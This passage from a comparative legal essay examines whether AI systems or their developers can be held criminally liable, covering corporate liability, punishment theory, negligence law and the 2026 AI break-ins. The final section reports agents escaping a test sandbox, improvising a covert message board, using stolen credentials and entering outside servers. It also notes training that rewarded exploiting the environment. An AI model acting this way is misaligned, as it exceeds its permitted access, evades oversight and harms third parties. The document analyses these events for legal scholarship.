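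A German draft law with quasi-criminal sanctions for companies failed in 2021. In May 2026 the government introduced an environmental crime bill that would also quadruple the maximum fines for companies, as the compliance advisers Pohlmann & Company explain in *Effectiveness becomes law* (2026). The bill was still before parliament when Petzsche and Bohn assessed it in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht* (2026), "The Reform Act on Environmental Criminal Law". Under the bill, the fines would still not be criminal convictions.

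### The people behind the company

All these rules start from what some human did, knew or neglected, and opponents of AI liability base their reply on this. Ye, who denies that any machine could have free will or feel punishment, argues that people who cite corporate liability misunderstand why punishing companies works. Merchants created companies to limit the risks of ventures such as sea trade. Shareholders and directors make a company's decisions with their own knowledge and will, and shareholders lose money when a court fines the company, so a fine pushes them to run it better. Ye finds hardly any human knowledge or will behind a criminal act by an autonomous AI.

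Weigend, in Germany, gives nearly the same reply. Companies can make free decisions through their boards and other organs, and their managers can respond to a sanction by compensating victims and preventing further offences. Today's robots can do none of this, although engineers may improve them through retraining and closer supervision. He concludes that robots and companies differ too much for a legal analogy, but leaves open the possibility that later robots will be sensitive to moral blame.

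The reply is weaker against lawyers who think that a company can be at fault in its own right. On this theory, which Horder describes and rejects, a company's routines and culture become independent of its individual members and shape what they do. The Australian Criminal Code partly adopts the theory by letting a court find that a company authorised or permitted an offence because its culture encouraged or tolerated it. Horder objects that a culture is a lasting state of affairs, whereas a fraud happens at a particular time, so a culture can explain a fraud without being one. This objection would not apply to an AI agent, because its entry into a server happens at a particular time and is recorded. But a company's culture still consists of what its people do and tolerate.

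The comparison also creates a problem for Liu Xianquan. A company's will comes entirely from its people. If an AI is like a company in this respect, its will must also come from people, but in a true responsibility gap no human has a guilty mind that could be attributed to the AI. The same obstacle applies to Abbott and Sarch's imputation argument. If a strong AI has a will of its own, as Liu supposes, then it is unlike a company, and he has to defend its capacity directly. The example of companies still helps him on the narrower question of penalties.

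A convicted company also differs from an AI in having assets of its own. Critics of corporate punishment object that fines hurt shareholders, creditors and employees who are not to blame for the managers' faults. Much the same objection applies to destroying a convicted AI, because that would hurt its owner. Weigend considers corporate criminal liability a product of pragmatic crime prevention, not consistent legal theory. A German lawyer could therefore agree that companies and AIs should be treated alike, and conclude that courts should convict neither.

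### Do countries that convict companies accept AI defendants?

If corporate liability made lawyers receptive to AI defendants, support for the idea should be strongest in the United States and weakest in Germany, but scholars' views in this debate do not fit that pattern well.

| Country | Treatment of companies | Open to AI culpability or punishment | Opposed, at least for now |
|---|---|---|---|
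| United States and Britain | Courts convict them | Hu | Abbott and Sarch, Krook |
| China | Courts convict them of offences extended to units | Liu Xianquan, Song and Guo | Ye, Liu Yanhong, Liu Renwen |
| Japan | Courts convict them under particular statutes | Imai, Nezu (culpability only) | Fukamachi, Matsumiya |
| Germany | Authorities and courts fine them | Gaede, Quarck | Gleß and Weigend, Möllenbeck |

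Gaede's defence of machine culpability, one of the most ambitious anywhere, comes from Germany, the only country here that does not convict companies. Companies are ordinary defendants in the United States, yet several states have barred AI personhood by statute. Familiarity with corporate defendants can also make people cautious, as Abbott and Sarch fear rights creep because of the history of companies. The table covers only the most prominent authors, so it does not show how common either view is among a country's lawyers.

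A country's treatment of companies more clearly affects how its scholars argue. German scholars who want to prosecute machines must first overcome the culpability principle, as Cornelius tries to do by drawing on corporate liability. Japanese and American scholars can start by asking what the law would gain. A Japanese research project did this from 2018 to 2023. According to Toyo University, its members started from the legal status of companies and asked what problems would arise if the law denied autonomous AI a similar status, and whether another legal device could solve them.

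### The AI as the company's employee

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis uses the comparison differently, keeping the company as the defendant and putting the AI in the place of the employee. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they replace employees with algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of what employees do. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that companies answer for their employees because they control them, benefit from their work and are best placed to correct them. He thinks the same reasons apply to algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) therefore calls an algorithm "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. The company would be liable for harm caused by such an algorithm as if a human employee had caused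 it.

Diamantis defines control as the power to design an algorithm, switch it off, modify it or override its decisions. In the price-list case, the employer can stop the agent and receives the list, while the developer designed the agent and earns money from it. Both companies might qualify, and a statute would have to specify whether both are liable.

Roman law offers a parallel. Mukherjee and Chang recall that slaves were not legal persons but could trade with a fund, the *peculium*, that their master let them manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for others only up to the value of the fund. But the Roman rule concerned debts, which a person can owe without having done anything wrong. Many crimes require intent or knowledge, which an AI may not have in the legal sense.

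Writing after the AI break-ins of 2026, Slabe (2026) objects in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that American and English law both require a human being with a guilty mind before a company can be convicted. Diamantis would let courts infer a culpable state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but prosecutors may struggle to prove a pattern, and a single intrusion is hardly one. Slabe also objects that the employee model ignores precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Diamantis found in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) that most available models for holding someone else liable for an algorithm's harm fail his criteria, although he remained hopeful about finding a better one.

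Weigend also doubts that a company can take over a robot's guilt. When the law treats the offences of managers or staff as the company's own, it transfers a blameworthy human decision to the company, but a robot's decision is not blameworthy. Transferring only the harmful event would create liability without fault, which is hard to reconcile with European criminal law. He prefers the theory that a company is to blame for its own poor organisation. This includes using a robot without making sure that the robot works properly, even if it learned the harmful behaviour on its own. Weigend compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and supervise it. Without such liability, he adds, firms might replace employees with robots to escape prosecution.

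He would still limit the rule to avoid discouraging the development of useful robots. A company would be liable only if it controlled the robot, benefited from its work and was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising it. He wants a separate statute for this. For a self-driving car, for example, it would have to specify whether the designer, manufacturer, programmer, seller or corporate owner is liable.

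Weigend intends this special liability for cases in which nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular person, including cases of unforeseeable self-learning. But he also requires that the company could have avoided the harm with proper care. Both conditions can be met if the exact cause is unknown but the company plainly skipped its tests. If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour and the company supervised the robot well, the company would not be liable under his proposal.

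Japan's dual-liability provisions already come close to this design, because they presume poor supervision and let the company prove otherwise. They apply only when a human has committed the offence, so the Japanese parliament would have to extend them to AI systems. Slabe proposes a new offence with a similar structure, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Nobody would need to establish what the system knew or intended. In the price-list case, the defendant would be the agent's developer, because the employer only used the agent. Copying one price list might well fall below the threshold.

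## Can an AI be punished, and what would it achieve?

An AI system has no shareholders who would lose money if a court fined it, so anyone who wants to convict the system itself has to explain what a sentence would do to it.

### What makes something a punishment

Abbott and Sarch adopt Hart's five-part definition of punishment. Punishment must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. It must respond to an offence against legal rules and fall on the actual or supposed offender. Human beings other than the offender must administer it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system. A court that convicted a model and ordered its deletion would meet four of these conditions. It might not meet the condition of unpleasantness, because as far as anyone knows an AI does not mind being deleted.

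Abbott and Sarch suggest several replies. One is that a punishment only has to be something people would normally dislike. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted the court to convict and imprison him, but prison was still a punishment because most people would hate it. The comparison with AI is weak, though, because no known group of machines normally dislikes being shut down.

Another reply is that something can be bad for a being that feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that a plant does well or badly according to the functions built into its form of life. Perhaps an AI likewise has an interest in continuing to work. Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because he thought interests arise from desires and aims, which require some awareness. The requirement that punishment be bad for the one punished makes more sense on Feinberg's view, because a court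 could punish a lawnmower if having functions were enough.

Finally, a court could convict an AI without punishing it, or pass the sentence on to people who had agreed to answer for the AI. Either approach avoids the question of whether an AI can find punishment unpleasant, but its supporters still have to explain what purpose the conviction serves.

### Retribution

Retributivists hold that offenders should get what they deserve even if nothing else comes of it. Abbott and Sarch imagine a murderer who is too infirm to offend again and whose punishment would remain secret. The punishment would deter nobody, but a retributivist would still see a reason for it. Similarly, suppose a court secretly deleted a retired model that had once broken into a server. To see any value in that, one has to believe both that the model was culpable and that it lost something that mattered to it. A future machine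 might be culpable without losing anything that mattered to it, because it could understand a reproach and still not care whether it continued to exist.

According to Giannini, even Hallevy thinks that retribution and deterrence are useless against robots but may be valuable against the people who took part in the offence.

People have often punished things that could not deserve it. Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, recalls that the Persian king Xerxes had a strait whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge across it. Wilson thinks Xerxes wanted to repay pain with pain and did not care that the water could not feel the blows. In 1926, Kentucky put a stray German shepherd in the electric chair for the attempted murder of a child. These cases help explain why people might want to punish a machine, but they are not evidence that a machine could deserve it.

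### Deterrence

A threat deters an offender who knows about it, connects it with what he is about to do and wants to avoid the penalty. The philosopher Peter Asaro adds that an offender must recognise that his choice resembles those for which others were punished. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists the usual ways of disciplining a human agent, such as dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions, and finds them very difficult to apply to AI agents. These measures all work by taking away something the agent wants to keep.

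*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal device called the "A-corp" for identifying AI systems, replies that a penalty need not frighten or hurt a machine to deter it. The machine only needs to behave as if it had goals, because that is enough to predict how it will respond. On this view, researchers can test whether a penalty deters.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports such an experiment with a simulated society of AI agents. In one of its studies, most sanctioned agents committed another crime, after a median of one simulated hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more of that conflict.

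The other agents received only three sanctions in total, so the study is close to a study of Anchor alone. It still shows how a sanction can fail, because Anchor could read the sanction but nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to avoid one. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on what happens to it, and that technical controls must take over where sanctions fail.

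To be deterred, an agent must also remember the penalty. Krook points out that each new agent starts from scratch, which makes it hard to deter one by punishing another. A developer could include news of past convictions in every agent's instructions, but could just as well include the prohibition itself. In the British tests, such a prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5. Abbott and Sarch also think building an AI to obey the law from the start would probably work better than building it to respond to convictions.

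Some writers have considered making machines that fear punishment. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) note the objection that this could create artificial suffering. A developer able to give a machine that fear could presumably train it to avoid the crime instead.

Deterring other people is more promising. Bentham argued that it was pointless to punish children and the insane because threats do not affect them. Hart replied that punishing them might still make other people obey the law more. Destroying a machine might likewise make its developers and owners more careful, although a direct charge on them could have much the same effect.

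The owner's loss may also be small. Fortune (2015) published an imagined case in which a robot snatches a purse. The judge orders the robot's memory erased and gives the robot to the victim for twelve months. The victim is glad to have a free servant. The owner is annoyed at losing the robot and having to retrain it, but prefers this to going to prison for assault. In effect, the owner has compensated the victim with a year of the robot's labour, which a civil court could have ordered without finding the robot guilty.

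### Hallevy's converted penalties

Incapacitation requires only that an offender is dangerous and that the state can stop it. Hallevy relies on incapacitation and rehabilitation because penalties that work through pain would fail on a machine. Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015) gives the example of a robot butler, to which fifty lashes would mean nothing. In his preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), Hallevy concedes that perhaps the law should not make machines criminally liable. But he writes that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless legislatures change the basic definitions of criminal law.

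He converts human penalties by asking what each one takes from a person and finding the equivalent for a machine. He explained the method in a *Washington Post* interview quoted in the Afflictor blog post *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*. Prison takes away freedom, and a company's freedom is its legal capacity to do business, so a company sentenced to six years may not trade for six years. A robot's freedom is the freedom to do its useful daily tasks, so a court would ban it from doing them. The equivalent of the death penalty would be to shut the robot down.

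Hallevy doubts that imprisonment would be as effective for robots as for humans, and prefers community service. A household robot that committed an offence could spend some months cleaning streets or helping in a library. The same kind of work can replace a fine, since a robot has no money. Ungless and colleagues note that the legal scholars Rachel Charney and S. M. Solaiman have criticised these proposals, which Charney considers poorly thought out.

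Applying human penalties to an AI keeps the form of each penalty but often moves the burden to someone else. A person sentenced to sweep streets loses time he would rather spend differently. As far as anyone can tell, a robot does not prefer housework to sweeping streets, so its owner bears the loss. Liu Xianquan's graduated penalties in China raise the same problem whenever they do not frustrate any wish of the machine.

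For software, some of the converted penalties fail even as a burden on the owner. One household robot cannot clean a street and a kitchen at the same time, but a language model sentenced to help a library could continue its ordinary work, because its operator can start another copy. The sentence would use some of the operator's computing power without interrupting the business.

### Which copy is the offender?

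A language model is a large file of numbers that a developer produces by training. The developer can run thousands of copies of the same file at once. The copies differ in their instructions, their tools and the text they have dealt with so far. In the price-list case, one copy entered the supplier's server while others were answering emails or writing software for other customers. To sentence the offender to deletion, a court would have to answer Kızılırmak's question of what counts as the offender.

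| Possible offender | What deletion would take away | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The single run that entered the server | The record of a task that was already finished | Every other copy, with the same tendency |
| The agent as the employer set it up | Its instructions, stored notes and tools | The model, which the employer could set up again |
| The model in all its copies | The tendency itself, and a product many customers use | Downloaded copies, if the developer had released the model |

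None of these choices serves every purpose of punishment. Retribution seems to require punishing the single run that committed the act, but that run ended when it delivered the file. Deleting its record would also destroy the best evidence against the people involved. Incapacitation requires shutting down the model, because the tendency to use other people's passwords is in its parameters, but this would also shut down thousands of copies that had done nothing wrong.

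The problem does not arise with a human offender, because the same person remembers the crime, has the criminal tendency and is imprisoned. In an AI system, the memory is in a log, the tendency is in the model, and any money belongs to a company.

The model may not behave consistently. Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in about one run in five, so a prosecutor who charged it would be accusing it of something it usually did not do. The developer might also have replaced the model with a newer version by the time of the trial. Ungless and colleagues ask who "the accused" would be when an AI is distributed or exists in several versions.

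A legislature could define what counts as one AI, much as company law determines what counts as one company. The A-corp is a proposal of this kind. The court would then know whom to name in the indictment, and the rule would help with compensation if the named entity had money. But deletion would still not hurt a run that had already ended, and it would still destroy copies that had not offended.

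### Retraining without a conviction

Unlike prison officers dealing with a prisoner, developers can change a model's tendencies directly. They can train it further on examples of the conduct they want, or reward some responses and penalise others. This looks like more effective rehabilitation than any human offender has received, and Imai in Japan and Quarck in Germany recommend similar measures as penalties.

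Ungless and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers call punishing a machine. In some experiments, people take points or power away from a robot to train it, whereas legal punishment responds to an offence. Retraining belongs with the first, because developers retrain models that have committed no offence, to improve them. Anthropic, for example, found less of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its later models and credited changes in training, made without any criminal conviction.

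Even if some developers will not retrain a dangerous model unless a court makes them, as a defender of punishment might argue, the court could order retraining of every copy as a security measure, without a verdict of guilt. Whether the order was a punishment or a security measure, experts would have to test afterwards whether the retraining had worked, since a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

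A conviction could still offer a public finding, after a fair hearing, that someone had done wrong. An owner who is about to lose valuable software deserves a hearing to protect that property. An administrative court could provide one, but only a criminal court can add condemnation.

### Expressing condemnation

Condemnation must be addressed to someone, but scholars disagree about whether the offender must be among those addressed. Gleß and Weigend, and also Gaede, hold that a reproach makes sense only if the offender can understand it, which rules out present machines. Others care more about how the verdict affects the victim and the public.

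Medieval judges seem to have had the public in mind when they punished animals. According to Wilson, a French court tried a pig in 1494 for killing a baby in its cradle. The judge declared the court's "detestation and horror" of the crime and sentenced the pig to hang as an example. The parents and neighbours could understand this, though the pig could not.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze objects that blaming something that cannot be responsible is "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues think that blaming an AI may still help victims, and that condemning it would show developers what standard of conduct society expects. Christina Mulligan goes further and argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of somebody else, such as the developer, when a robot appears to have caused their suffering.

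Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI because of the drawbacks. They also worry that people who got used to taking revenge on machines might treat one another worse. The researcher Kate Darling proposes protecting robots from cruelty partly for this reason.

A court could also condemn what happened without condemning the machine, by finding that the victim was wronged and convicting a company that had failed to test its product. Psychologists would need to study whether victims would accept that.

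### What the public wants

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents recruited online and repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read a short story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. The story described the actor as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous.

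On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants rated how responsible the actor was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it did. The table gives the averages.

| Rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines that they thought were barely aware of their actions, though less than they wanted to punish humans. They also wanted to punish autonomous machines more than supervised ones.

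Participants who read about a machine wanted it punished, but on average they did not think punishment would deter it (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They did think that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for civil and criminal liability.

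Lima and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to punish a machine if they thought punishment would deter it or achieve retribution (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28). Participants who thought a machine could reform did not want to punish it any more than others did (−0.02), which does not support the paper's suggestion that reform may be what people really want when they ask for punishment. The correlations for deterrence and retribution are modest, and they do not show whether these beliefs caused the desire to punish or the reverse.

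The survey leaves doubt about how strong the demand for punishment is. The average rating was around the middle of the scale, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine. The rating did not specify a penalty, so some participants may have been thinking of a repair. The survey also predates the chatbots and agents that people now use every day, which may have changed attitudes.

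Ungless and colleagues reviewed the research four years later and found very little on what punishment people expect. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims are left dissatisfied whether the law punishes the AI or a human in its place. Nobody knows whether people regard deletion as a punishment, though other research suggests that they do not see being switched off as harmful in itself. In one experiment, participants hesitated to turn off a robot only when it objected and said that it was afraid of the dark.

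People may also act differently from what they say in surveys. In another experiment, a computer program cheated participants when dividing a sum of money. They gave up part of their own share so that the computer would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. Punishing a machine might satisfy someone at the time but seem foolish to them a week later.

### Trust in the law, or a way out for the responsible

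This evidence could be read as a warning to lawmakers. Abbott and Sarch accept that if most people think a robot is to blame and the courts never condemn it, criminal law could lose some of its legitimacy. Some make a similar argument for punishing companies, that people obey a legal system more readily when it reflects their sense of who is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher and Möllenbeck both call this mismatch between public blame and legal condemnation a retribution gap.

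But Abbott and Sarch compare satisfying the public's demand to giving in to mob justice. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld thinks people can learn to control their retributive feelings, and Henrik Sætra considers the mismatch dangerous only if it destabilises institutions. The responses of Lima's participants also give lawmakers a reason for caution, since a court might lose trust by imposing penalties most people thought pointless.

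On the other reading, a legal system that met the demand would give companies someone else to blame. Ungless and colleagues cite the term "agency laundering" for attempts by people or companies to distance themselves from results they are responsible for. They see one such attempt in a Canadian civil case, in which a customer sued Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed them. The airline was held as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. If the law had treated the chatbot as a defendant, the airline would have had a better chance of shifting the blame to it.

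Punishing the machine need not clear its owner. Wilson quotes a rule from the Book of Exodus under which an ox that killed someone was stoned and its owner went free. If the owner knew that the ox tended to gore people and had not kept it in, he was put to death as well. A modern statute could likewise make the developer's guilt independent of the machine's. In practice, the developer might still escape prosecution, because prosecutors have limited time and public anger may fade once the machine has been sentenced.

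Lima's survey suggests that people do not treat blame as a fixed amount, in which blaming the machine more means blaming the company less. Participants wanted to punish not only the machine but also others connected with it, such as its manufacturer. When the machine was autonomous, they blamed its supervisor less but the others more. However, they rated everyone at once, without first learning that a court had deleted the AI. The survey therefore does not show whether people would blame the company less after such a sentence, when it would hope to be left alone.

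## Does existing law leave harm by AI unpunished?

Most proposals to convict an AI system, or at least to call it culpable, start from the responsibility gap. They are much less persuasive if courts can already convict a person or a company for most of the harm AI does. Whether courts can do so depends on the kind of harm. Every legal system compared here punishes people who kill through carelessness, though Britain and the United States require serious carelessness. Legislators wrote the offences of unauthorised computer access for intruders who mean to get in, which became important when AI systems broke into companies' servers in 2026.

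Harm can go unpunished without there being a gap in the law. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* ("Responsibility for Innovation in Criminal Law"), distinguishes misfortune from wrongdoing. People see a harmful event as a misfortune if they trace it to natural causes rather than anyone's will, and as a wrong only if they think somebody did it. Self-learning machines blur this distinction, so lawyers have to decide how to classify a crash or a break-in that no human chose. Under negligence law, the answer depends on what the people behind the machine should have done.

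### Careless killing

*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) compares negligence in Germany and the United States. In Germany, people are guilty of negligence if they caused a harm they could have foreseen and did not take the care that would have prevented it. Someone who touches a wire with no reason to suspect that it sets off a bomb is not guilty, because they could not have foreseen the explosion. A train driver who sees a child on the track too late to stop is not guilty either, because the driver can foresee the death but cannot prevent it. American prosecutors must also prove a gross departure from reasonable care, and English law requires gross negligence for manslaughter.

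Even the makers of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do. Gless and colleagues return to the comparison between makers and a zoo director who sets a tiger free, and conclude that makers should be liable in some cases but not all.

Courts avoid these extremes by deciding how much detail a defendant must have been able to foresee. Hihara cites a 1976 judgment of the Sapporo High Court about an electric scalpel, which held that the defendant must have been able to foresee the particular harm and the basic course of events that led to it, and that a vague unease is not enough. In 2000 the Japanese Supreme Court applied this test to a fire in a railway tunnel. The defendant could not have known that stray current would burn a conducting path through the equipment, but it was enough that he could have foreseen that current flowing for a long time where it did not belong might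 start a fire. On this reasoning, the maker of a self-driving car needs only to have been able to foresee the car failing to recognise a pedestrian, even without knowing which pattern in its data would mislead it.

German courts have even convicted people when nobody could identify the substance that caused the harm. From late 1980, customers who used a leather spray reported breathing trouble, fever and, in some cases, life-threatening fluid in the lungs. The manufacturer changed the ingredients, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 its directors decided to improve the warnings but not recall the spray. The trial court convicted them of negligent bodily injury for four cases before the meeting and of intentional bodily injury for 38 cases after it. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice held that a court may find that a product caused an injury without identifying the harmful substance,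 provided it can rule out other causes. It also held that producers must recall a product that proves dangerous. A developer that keeps selling a system after a series of similar injuries therefore can't defend itself just by saying that nobody understands the model.

Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* ("The Direction of Criminal Attribution in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), argues that some gap remains. The article retells a case discussed by Jan Joerden, in which a navigation device told a driver beside the Rhine to turn right in thick fog. There was a ferry at that point but no bridge, and the driver and a passenger drowned. The maker of an ordinary device could have foreseen the danger and programmed a warning, but Chu doubts that the maker would be liable if the device had learned to give such directions by itself, outside human control. Chu would still narrow negligence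 rather than try to close this gap, because a broad offence of negligence would hold back the technology.

The gap in this example is smaller than Chu suggests. Fog and ferry crossings are well-known dangers. A maker who lets the device learn new routes can still foresee that it may treat a ferry as a road, and can program it not to. The device's learning excuses the maker only if the type of danger is new, not just the particular mistake.

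Proving that the harm was avoidable may be a bigger obstacle for prosecutors. In a 2003 Japanese case, a driver entered a junction without slowing enough and collided with a car going about 70 kilometres an hour. The other driver had been drinking, was looking for a dropped phone and had ignored a flashing red light. The Supreme Court found reasonable doubt about whether the defendant could have avoided the crash even at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour. In an AI case, the prosecution would similarly have to prove that proper testing would have revealed the fault. That may be impossible if the system fails once in millions of uses.

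Even a foreseeable and avoidable death may count as a permitted risk. In 2014, 3,377 people died on German roads, mostly because of human error. If self-driving cars kill fewer people, Gless and colleagues think society has good reason to accept the remaining accidents, even though makers could prevent them by not selling the cars. They would hold producers, programmers and owners liable only for failing to take reasonable measures, much as Gleß and Weigend would limit makers' liability in Germany. After isolated malfunctions, the producer would have to look for the cause and, if reprogramming did not help, take the car off the market. A producer who left it on sale could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide.

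Gless and colleagues also expect the law to become more lenient as people get used to robots. If a tree falls on a walker, the person who suggested the walk is not responsible, because falling trees are part of life. Once self-driving cars are common, their unavoidable malfunctions might count as the same kind of risk. Familiarity is a weak reason for leniency, since people may get used to a danger that a company could easily remove. The argument holds only because Gless and colleagues would still punish preventable errors in design, programming and operation.

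The duty to act after a sale is less certain in the United States. More than thirty states impose some duties on producers after a sale, such as warning customers, but courts have repeatedly refused to require producers to update what they have sold. Most of these rules come from civil law, though they influence what a criminal court considers reasonable. These rules suit AI badly, because developers often find a model's faults only after release and can update it when customers are already using it.

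In China, Zhou (2026), in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, shifts the focus of negligence to an earlier stage, when developers plan for risk. Zhou requires less precise foresight than the Sapporo court did, but more than unease. A developer need only be able to foresee an uncertain danger that is hard to describe in detail. In exchange, guilt depends mainly on whether the developer first collected information about the risks and then designed a systematic plan to eliminate them, as far as the technology of the time reasonably allowed.

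The duty to plan makes fault easier to prove, because investigators can read the plan, or find that there is none, without reconstructing how the machine reached its decision. It also covers a company that did not foresee a particular danger because it never looked for one. Like Gless and colleagues, Zhou accepts permitted risk and lets people rely on others to behave properly, so a developer with a good plan would not be punished even if the system killed someone. If the plan was poor or missing, a prosecutor would still have to show that a better one would have prevented the death. The main difference is that Gless and colleagues mostly describe what makers must do to products, while Zhou treats the plan as the core of the duty.

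### Drivers and the companies behind them

The first defendants in cases involving automated driving have been the people in the driver's seat. Hihara analyses a Japanese crash of 29 April 2018 on the Tomei Expressway. The car had a Level 2 system, which can steer, accelerate and brake but leaves the driver in charge at all times. The driver became so sleepy that he could hardly watch the road, but he kept driving and fell asleep. When the car in front changed lanes, the system accelerated towards a stationary motorcycle that it had failed to detect. The crash killed one person near the motorcycle and injured two others.

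The defence argued that a driver who trusts such a system notices danger only when the system behaves strangely, which may be later than an ordinary driver would notice it. In March 2020 the Yokohama District Court rejected this. It reasoned that the driver had known that he was responsible and that the system might not react properly. He had passed several emergency bays where he could have rested or changed places with a passenger, so his negligence lay in continuing to drive. The car's data also showed that an awake driver could have prevented the crash. The car had reached at most 38 kilometres an hour, and the court calculated that braking 19 metres before the motorcycle would have been enough.

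Hihara accepts that falling asleep was negligent, but thinks the court treated the car too much like an ordinary one. He would have asked when the driver should have noticed the malfunction and braked. He also criticises the court for ignoring the malfunction when sentencing the driver. His point matters more for a driver who is awake but reacts a second late because the system has always stopped the car in time before. Courts that held such drivers to the ordinary standard would punish them for reliance that the product encourages.

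The Japanese parliament has changed who can be liable for a crash involving a self-driving car, without making the car itself a defendant. The possible offence depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and the human must be ready to take over. That person is still legally a driver and can be guilty of negligent driving causing death. At Level 4, no human needs to be ready to drive, but the law requires a designated supervisor. Supervising does not count as driving, so prosecutors would have to use the general offences of negligently causing death. The supervisor's legal duties would help a court decide what care the supervisor should have taken.

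After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the inattentive safety driver but not the company. Federal investigators nevertheless listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing causes. People predictably lose concentration when they supervise a car that almost always drives well. Under Zhou's approach, a court would ask what Uber had planned to do about that. American law allows prosecutors to charge a company over a death, so Uber avoided prosecution because of how prosecutors judged its conduct.

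Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to blame the person in the car than the people who designed the system, which is a problem of evidence and priorities. A fully driverless car has no driver to blame, but investigators can still examine the company's tests, warnings and reactions to earlier accidents.

### The break-ins of 2026

Prosecutors face a different difficulty when an AI breaks into a computer and nobody is hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tucker's Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that the system was seeking information it needed to complete a task. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI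 admitted responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The test measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI asked its models to hack, but only inside the test environment. According to the company's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents turned a tool for storing software into an improvised message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in that tool to reach the internet. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could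 read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had received warnings. About a month before 27 June, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents access the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents moving through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The report concedes that some signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment to get around broken or missing tools.

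Anthropic then said its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google also reported an incident. The companies called these break-ins unintended, and no evidence has emerged that anyone told the models to attack outsiders. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had brought criminal charges by mid-October, although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

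### What prosecutors could charge

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offence that year to spare people who access someone else's files by accident. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) cites a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew, when they acted, the facts that made their access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew that their models had no permission to enter Hugging Face, but that does not show that they knew the models were entering it.

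The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the break-in would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, since a company can be guilty through an employee's intent. But the replacement adds what the actual case lacks, a human being who chose to enter the servers. Ohm's comparison shows what an AI could do without anyone committing a crime, but it does not offer a way to convict OpenAI under the existing statute.

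Former prosecutors disagree about what existing law allows. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage after intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Because the access must be intentional, this offence would not obviously cover a careless test.

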